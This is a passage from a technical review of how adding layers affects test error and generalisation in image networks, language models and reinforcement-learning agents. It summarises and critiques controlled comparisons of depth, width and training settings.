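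The theorem treats the network as fixed before the n examples are drawn, so it only weakly explains the gap after training. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of about 0.015 on the gap for a fixed network, while the term n^(−1/q) is 0.40 at q = 10.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five residual networks, with 18 to 152 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each class, they computed the dimension of the final hidden representation and the gap between training and test error, which gave 50 data points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Classes with higher-dimensional representations had larger gaps. This result doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because it pools classes and networks, and some classes are harder than others. Within a single very deep network, the link between a layer's dimension and generalisation grew stronger towards the output, but this compares layers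 rather than networks of different depths.

Their one controlled experiment changed width, narrowing the third hidden layer of a fully connected network of depth 6 from 100 units to 10. The dimension of that layer's output fell, but the network's norm product rose, and the gap didn't shrink consistently. Forcing the data through fewer dimensions isn't enough to narrow the gap if the remaining layers become more sensitive.

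Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, propose that early layers help later ones by changing during training, so that the later layers receive a slightly different version of each example at every stage, much as if the training set included altered copies. They tested this by joining the early layers of a 20-layer residual network from one stage of training to the later layers from another. On CIFAR-10, the later layers from epoch 300 classified over 98% of the training images correctly with early layers from any epoch after 150, although the weights had moved by about 7% in between. Predictions were similarly stable on test images. With 40% of the training labels randomised, much of this stability disappeared.

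Random labels also widen the gap for other reasons, so this evidence is correlational. A more direct test kept the trained early layers fixed and retrained the later ones, which lowered accuracy and robustness. This result fits the proposal, but the drop may also have occurred because retraining broke a fit between the early and later layers that only joint training produces.

Ruan and colleagues bound the gap by the total variation distance between the features seen during training and those of new examples, plus a small error term. They acknowledge that they can't compute this distance. As defined, it compares a finite list of feature vectors with what is normally a continuous distribution, so it normally equals 1, its maximum. In all their experiments, they split a network at some layer and follow the two parts over time. They never compare a network with a deeper one, so they don't test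 whether adding layers would narrow the gap.

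## What happens to test error when layers are added

Adding layers to a network usually lowers its test error at first and then stops helping. In some experiments, adding still more layers raises the error again. Researchers have trained image networks with up to 1,202 layers, language models with up to 512 and reinforcement-learning agents with up to 1,024. The point at which extra layers stop helping depends on the network's width, the data and how well the training method suits deep networks.

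### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A deeper network is usually larger. If all layers have the same width, doubling the depth roughly doubles the parameters and the computation, and either could explain a lower test error. Researchers can keep the size fixed by making deeper networks narrower. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has about 12·N²·L parameters for L layers of width N, so a model with four times as many layers has to be half as wide to stay the same size. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared language models this way in *Don't be lazy*.

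The training errors need checking too. If two networks both fit the training data perfectly, any difference in their test errors is a difference in the gap between training and test error. If the deeper network has a lower training error, its lower test error may just reflect a better fit. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler avoided this ambiguity in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020) by comparing image networks that nearly all reached a training loss close to zero.

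Training settings are harder to keep fair because the best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, changes with depth. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as language models grew from 8 to 24 layers, with width increasing in proportion to depth. Reusing the 8-layer model's rate would therefore make the 24-layer model's steps twice as long as they should be. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) used one peak learning rate for language models with 2 to 80 layers, which may have put the deepest at a disadvantage.

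Most experiments on images are less controlled. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) added layers without making them narrower. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, matched the number of parameters in some comparisons, but trained all their networks with the same learning-rate schedule. Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag (2026), in *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?*, changed depth, width and size together.

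| Study | Layers in the main comparison | Same size? | Same training error? | Learning rate adjusted for depth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Residual Learning* | 110 and 1,202 | no | nearly | no |
| Zagoruyko and Komodakis | 40 and 1,001 | roughly | not controlled | no |
| Nichani and colleagues | 10 to 100 | no | nearly, except in the narrowest networks | no |
| Jalili Torkamani and colleagues | 2 and 4 | no | not controlled | two rates tried |
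| Dey and colleagues | 32 and 179 | yes | not controlled | yes, by a formula |
| Fahim and Karim | 32 and 64 | roughly | not controlled | no |

No study in the table controls all three. Test error also varies between runs of the same network that start from different random weights.

### Image networks that fit better with more layers

Before residual connections, adding layers could make a network fit its training data worse. *Deep Residual Learning* demonstrated this on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Going from 18 to 34 layers in an ordinary convolutional network raised the error on held-out images from 27.9% to 28.5%. The training error rose as well, even though the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed its result through the extra layers unchanged. The problem was therefore optimization error, and training for three times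 as long didn't solve it.

Residual connections make this copying easy. With them, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for 18 layers, and its training error was also much lower. Networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers had errors of 22.9%, 21.8% and 21.4%. In these networks, depth lowered the test error largely by improving the fit to the training data, although going from 101 to 152 layers lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points.

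A narrower study on CIFAR-10, *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), compared eight models from three families of convolutional networks. Extra layers helped mainly in architectures whose connections made training easier.

### Image networks that already fit the training data

Once a network fits nearly all its training images, adding layers can't reduce training error much, but it can still change the gap between training and test error. In *Deep Residual Learning*, test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and an average of 6.61% with 110, then rose to 7.93% with 1,202. The 1,202-layer network's training error was below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network, so the increase of 1.3 points came almost entirely from a wider gap. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images, compared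 with 1.7 million in the smaller one.

Two later experiments showed that having over 1,000 layers does not inevitably cause this increase. The original design applied a ReLU after adding each correction, which repeatedly removed negative values from the running total. In the first experiment, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved the ReLU and the normalisation step inside the correction, so that neither operation altered the running total directly. The table shows percentage errors on test images for CIFAR-10 and on held-out images for ImageNet.

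| Images | Layers | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 6.61 | 6.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 | 5.93 | 5.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,001 | 7.61 | 4.92 |
| ImageNet | 152 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | 200 | 21.8 | 20.7 |

On both datasets, the deepest network did worse than the next deepest in the original order but better in the new one. One reason is that the 1,001-layer network's training loss fell very slowly at first in the original order, and the new order removed this difficulty. At 110 and 164 layers, the new order instead narrowed the gap between training and test performance, giving a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error. On ImageNet, the original 200-layer network had a lower training error than the 152-layer one but a higher test error, which suggests that this gap was the problem there too.

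In the second experiment, from *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016), residual blocks were skipped at random at each training step. The chance of skipping rose to one half for the last block, and the finished network used every block. The test error was 5.25% with 110 layers and 4.91% with 1,202. Without skipping, it was 6.41% and 6.67%, so the deeper network's error was higher by only about 0.3 points, compared with 1.3 in the original experiment. The two experiments differed mainly in the training schedule and the choice of stopping point, so a large part of the original increase may have had little to do with depth.

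Nichani and colleagues tested more depths under one training schedule, training residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, three times at each depth. For networks whose first stage had 16, 32 or 64 channels, test loss fell and then rose as depth increased. Training loss was close to zero, so the gap between training and test loss widened as test loss rose. They saw the same rise with 5,000 training images and in simpler convolutional networks without residual connections. With enough layers, the simpler networks' test accuracy fell to about that of a fully connected network.

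A poorly chosen learning rate might explain some of these results, but not all. Nichani and colleagues also studied the kernel method that an infinitely wide convolutional network becomes when its features stay fixed. This method has an exact solution, so it needs no learning rate. On 500 training pictures of planes and trucks, its test loss also fell and then rose as depth increased.

A linear version of the kernel suggests a reason. It compares two pictures by multiplying pixels of one by pixels of the other and taking a weighted sum of the products. If the network averages over all positions before its output, a version with no convolutional layers compares only the total brightness of the pictures. Adding layers shifts the weight towards pairs of pixels in nearby positions. In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, so it ignores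 relations between neighbouring pixels.

For a row of four pixels and filters that cover three, each layer eventually multiplies the weight on pixels in the same position by 2.62. The factor is 2.41 for neighbouring positions, 2 for positions two apart and 1 for positions three apart. After 20 layers, neighbouring positions have about a fifth of the weight of the same position, and positions two apart have less than 1%. The best depth is intermediate, where the kernel compares small patches. This calculation is for linear networks with fixed features, so it may not explain why test error rises in ordinary networks, which learn their features.

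Experiments disagree about how width affects the depth at which extra layers start to increase test loss, so width alone doesn't determine that depth. In Nichani and colleagues' narrowest networks, with 8 channels in the first stage, the test loss levelled off without clearly rising. Those networks needed many more layers to reach zero training loss, so additional layers were still improving the fit. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports instead that the test loss could rise again with depth in narrow networks, while adding layers to wide networks was more reliable.

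### Deeper or wider image networks

For image networks with similar numbers of parameters, extra width can replace hundreds of layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis widened residual networks and compared them with He and colleagues' 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10. The 1,001-layer network has 10.2 million parameters and had a test error of 4.92%. A 40-layer network with layers four times as wide as in the original design has 8.9 million parameters and had an error of 4.53%. A 16-layer network with 11 million parameters had an error of 4.27%. The 40-layer network also trained eight times faster than the 1,001-layer network, because graphics processors can compute the units of one layer in parallel but have to compute the layers in order.

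They also varied depth at a fixed width. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 test errors from these runs, which used different image preprocessing from the runs above.

| Layers | 8 times the original width | 10 times the original width |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.81% | 4.56% |
| 22 | 4.38% | 4.44% |
| 28 | not tested | 4.17% |
| 40 | 4.66% | not tested |

Among networks eight times the original width, one with 22 layers had lower test error than one with 40, although the 40-layer network had twice as many parameters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that these networks succeed mostly because of their residual blocks and that extreme depth adds little. They also found no sign that great depth has a regularising effect, since wide networks with as many parameters did at least as well.

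Their ImageNet results are more favourable to depth. They widened networks with 18 and 34 layers, and three pairs had roughly equal numbers of parameters.

| 18 layers: parameters | 18 layers: error | 34 layers: parameters | 34 layers: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.9 million | 27.1% | 21.8 million | 26.8% |
| 45.6 million | 25.6% | 48.6 million | 24.5% |
| 101.8 million | 24.1% | 86.0 million | 23.4% |

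Zagoruyko and Komodakis describe the accuracies as similar, but the deeper network was better in all three pairs, and in two of them it had fewer parameters. Among larger models, a widened 50-layer network had 21.9% error, slightly below the 22.2% of a thinner 152-layer network. So going from 18 to 34 layers seems to help on ImageNet even at equal size, while going from 50 to 152 does not.

A small experiment with fully connected networks illustrates how much training settings can matter. Jalili Torkamani and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The depth-2 network had 120 hidden units and 95,410 parameters. The depth-4 network had hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units and 561,470 parameters. They trained each network with every combination of two learning rates and two strengths of weight penalty, for eight configurations in total.

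| Learning rate | Weight penalty | Test error, depth 2 | Test error, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 11.78% | 12.44% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 11.94% | 12.37% |
| 0.0005 | none | 12.32% | 11.23% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 11.48% | 12.10% |

The deeper network had lower test error in only one of the four settings. But with the best setting for each network chosen on separate validation images, test error was 11.23% at depth 4 and 11.48% at depth 2, a difference of 25 of the 10,000 test images. The average test loss of these two networks was the same to four decimal places. This experiment can't show whether depth helps, because each configuration was run only once and changing the settings moved the shallow network's error by up to 0.84 points, more than three times the difference between the two chosen networks.

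### Language models of the same size

For language models, test error usually means the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of one). When this loss falls by 0.1, the correct token typically gets about 10% more probability. Researchers count each transformer block as one layer, although it contains several weight matrices, so layer counts are not comparable with those for image networks.

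The gap between training and test loss matters less for language models than for image models, because language models often see each piece of training text only once. Fahim and Karim trained their models this way and note that the loss on each new batch is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. If a deeper model has a higher final loss, this is because it learned less from the same text, not because it memorised repeated examples.

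In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. A width of about 100 times the number of layers worked best, and many later models kept this ratio. Dey and colleagues argue that the comparison was biased against deep models, because the standard training settings work less well for them than for shallower models.

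Their method, CompleteP, changes how strongly each layer contributes. A residual network with L layers updates its hidden vector h by

h ← h + L^(−α) · F(h),

where F is the correction that the layer computes. Ordinary transformers use no such factor. CompleteP sets α = 1 and adjusts the learning rates and other settings to match. This is the same scaling that Huang, Sun and Wu used to keep their bound for residual networks independent of depth.

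An earlier proposal was α = 1/2, which also keeps very deep networks stable. Suppose that F multiplies h by two weights, w₁ and w₂. For each layer to contribute its share of what the network learns, each weight must change by order L^(α−1) during a training step. The part of the update that is linear in those changes is then of order 1/L, and the part that contains their product is of order L^(α−2), which is smaller by a factor of L^(α−1). With α = 1/2 and 100 layers, this factor is about a tenth, so each layer behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. With α = 1, the factor doesn't shrink as layers are added, so settings tuned on a shallow model are more likely to suit a deep one.

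Dey and colleagues tuned their settings on 2-layer models and carried them over to deeper ones. The table shows loss on held-out text for models with about 1.5 billion parameters (excluding word embeddings), each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Scaling of the layers | 32 layers of width 1,984 | 179 layers of width 832 | Cost of the extra depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
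| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

CompleteP roughly halved the increase in loss from going from 32 to 179 layers. Unsuitable training settings therefore explain about half of the deep model's disadvantage, but the 32-layer model was still better. The shallower model also did better with more data. With 300 million parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, CompleteP gave a loss of 2.443 for 24 layers and 2.497 for 125.

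Moderate extra depth raised the loss only slightly. With CompleteP, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could have up to about 97 layers (a width of 11.8 times the number of layers) and stay within 1% of the best loss. Without CompleteP's depth scaling, the limit was about 44 layers (a ratio of 38.7).

Fahim and Karim interpret similar results as evidence of a critical depth beyond which adding layers raises the loss. They trained 30 transformers on one text collection. Among the largest, a model with 32 layers had a loss of 2.298, and one with 64 narrower layers had 2.417. The deeper model had 7% fewer parameters, but by the scaling exponent they quote from Kaplan and colleagues, that explains only about 0.01 of the 0.119 difference. They attribute the rest to training signals fading before they reach the earliest layers.

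But their evidence for a critical depth is weak. Each model was trained only once, and all used the same peak learning rate, which was also a problem for deep models in Dey and colleagues' experiments. At a fixed width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. The rise and partial fall could easily be chance.

Their formula also conflicts with their results. It puts the critical depth at 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which is 19 layers for a width of 2,432. Yet their best model with about 3 billion parameters had that width and 40 layers. The experiments also don't support their suggestion, based on the same formula, that GPT-3, with 96 layers, and Llama 3 70B, with 80, are about four times too deep.

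Having too few layers also reduces accuracy. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared models with 9 and 36 layers, both with 1.01 billion parameters and the same amount of computation. The 36-layer model was better throughout. This fits Dey and colleagues' finding that a model of about this size does best with a few dozen layers. Neither experiment alone shows that deeper models, or wider ones, are always better.

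The best depth grows slowly with the size of the model. In Dey and colleagues' experiments it was 16 layers at 50 million parameters, 24 at 300 million and 32 at 1.5 billion. The training data grew in proportion to the parameters, so this also agrees in direction with Sonoda and colleagues' theory, in which the best depth k*(n) grows with the sample size. The best ratio of width to depth rose from 32 to 43 to 62. Llama 3 has 80 layers at 70 billion parameters and 126 at 405 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192 and so a ratio of 102, which does not obviously depart from this trend.

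### What the added layers of a language model do

Many layers of large language models contribute little. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies that found redundant layers, and an explanation that Sun and colleagues named the "curse of depth" in 2025. In most transformers, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before computing a correction, but adds the correction to the unscaled input. The resulting vector grows from layer to layer, so later corrections change it less, and the later layers output nearly the same vector they receive. For example, a correction of length 1 can turn a vector of length 20 by at most about 3 degrees.

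Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the rescaled input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth. *IMU-1* (2026) adopted this for a small language model and suggested that the benefit may increase with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested several designs in much deeper language models, with up to 512 layers, and its results suggest the opposite. Models with the √l correction got worse beyond 96 layers, while the standard design kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. A third design, which normalises the running vector after each addition, failed to train with 192 or more layers.

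The paper's method, also called LayerRoPE, widens the running vector instead of shrinking the corrections. Its loss fell almost steadily up to 512 layers and was the lowest of all the designs. When the learning rate was tuned for each design at each depth, LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every depth, and the √l correction still failed in deep models. The results for 512 layers at the shared learning rate come from a single run, so the final rise in the standard design's loss is less certain than the improvement before it.

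Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, estimated how much of a language model's loss depends on depth. They fitted about 200 published results from Chinchilla, a family of language models trained at many sizes, with the formula

loss = a/width^0.98 + b/depth^1.2 + c/data^0.30 + a constant.

The formula's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.4% on average. The part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth, though the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.3. Doubling the number of layers would therefore roughly halve that part and leave the rest of the loss unchanged.

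The number of parameters P grows like width² times depth, so if the exponents for width and depth are both exactly 1, the sum a/width + b/depth is smallest when both width and depth grow like P^(1/3). With thirty times the parameters, the best network would then have about three times the layers. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, the best depth only doubled over that range, which is reasonably close given the uncertainty in the exponents.

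Liu and colleagues considered three ways in which layers could produce such a curve. The layers could build successive levels of a composition, as in the theories of compositional targets. They could follow a smooth path in small steps, more accurately as layers are added. Or they could all make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. In the last case, the average of k independent errors has a mean square proportional to 1/k. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it also falls as 1/k.

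To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers measured how far each layer turns the hidden vector. In a model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers made small changes of similar size. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The rest stopped changing early, and the ones the researchers inspected were mostly the first tokens of documents. If the layers built up levels of a composition, simple inputs should stop changing early more often than this. Across models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions. A smooth path would make successive changes similar, so the evidence favours averaging.

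Experiments on small artificial tasks support this interpretation but also show why the exponent alone can't confirm it. Liu and colleagues trained residual networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When the 128 layers had independent random weights, the loss fell like 1/depth. When all 128 shared the same weights, and so followed a smooth path, the loss also fell like 1/depth at first, and fell like 1/depth³ only after long training. An incompletely trained model that follows a smooth path could therefore produce the same exponent as averaging.

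These measurements are evidence against the idea that language models use most of their layers to build compositions one level at a time. They don't rule out composition in the first and last layers, or on rare inputs that contribute little to the average loss. They also cover only the models that current training produces, so they don't show what other architectures could learn to do with the same depth.

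### Agents that learn by trial and error

The largest reported gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how larger networks in this field often did worse than smaller ones for a long time. Researchers improved the larger networks' performance by adding residual connections and normalisation, changing the loss, or removing weights during training.

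*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used networks of up to 1,024 layers, where most earlier work had used about two to five. The simulated agents had to walk to commanded positions or move objects, without demonstrations or a reward for partial progress. They learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to recognise which actions lead to which later states. Added depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, and some agents learned new ways of moving.

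These gains can't be compared directly with a fall in test error on a fixed set of images, because the agent collects its own training data. A network that acts better reaches more of the environment and gets better examples. Performance can therefore improve because the network fits its data better, handles new situations better or has better data to learn from. The experiments also tested learning from very little feedback, so they don't show that agents with frequent rewards need close to 1,000 layers.

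Other changes can replace some of the depth. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) used the same kind of learning and a similar network design, but had the network evaluate sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On a difficult maze, a 2-layer network trained this way did about as well as a 16-layer network that evaluated one action at a time. On a task with a simulated human body, using action sequences still helped as the networks got deeper, so depth and action sequences worked together.

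*ANCRe* (2026) instead lets the network learn which earlier layers feed into each later one, rather than always adding a correction to the layer just before. In a goal-reaching test based on the same line of work, a 16-layer network with learned connections matched or beat a standard 64-layer residual network.
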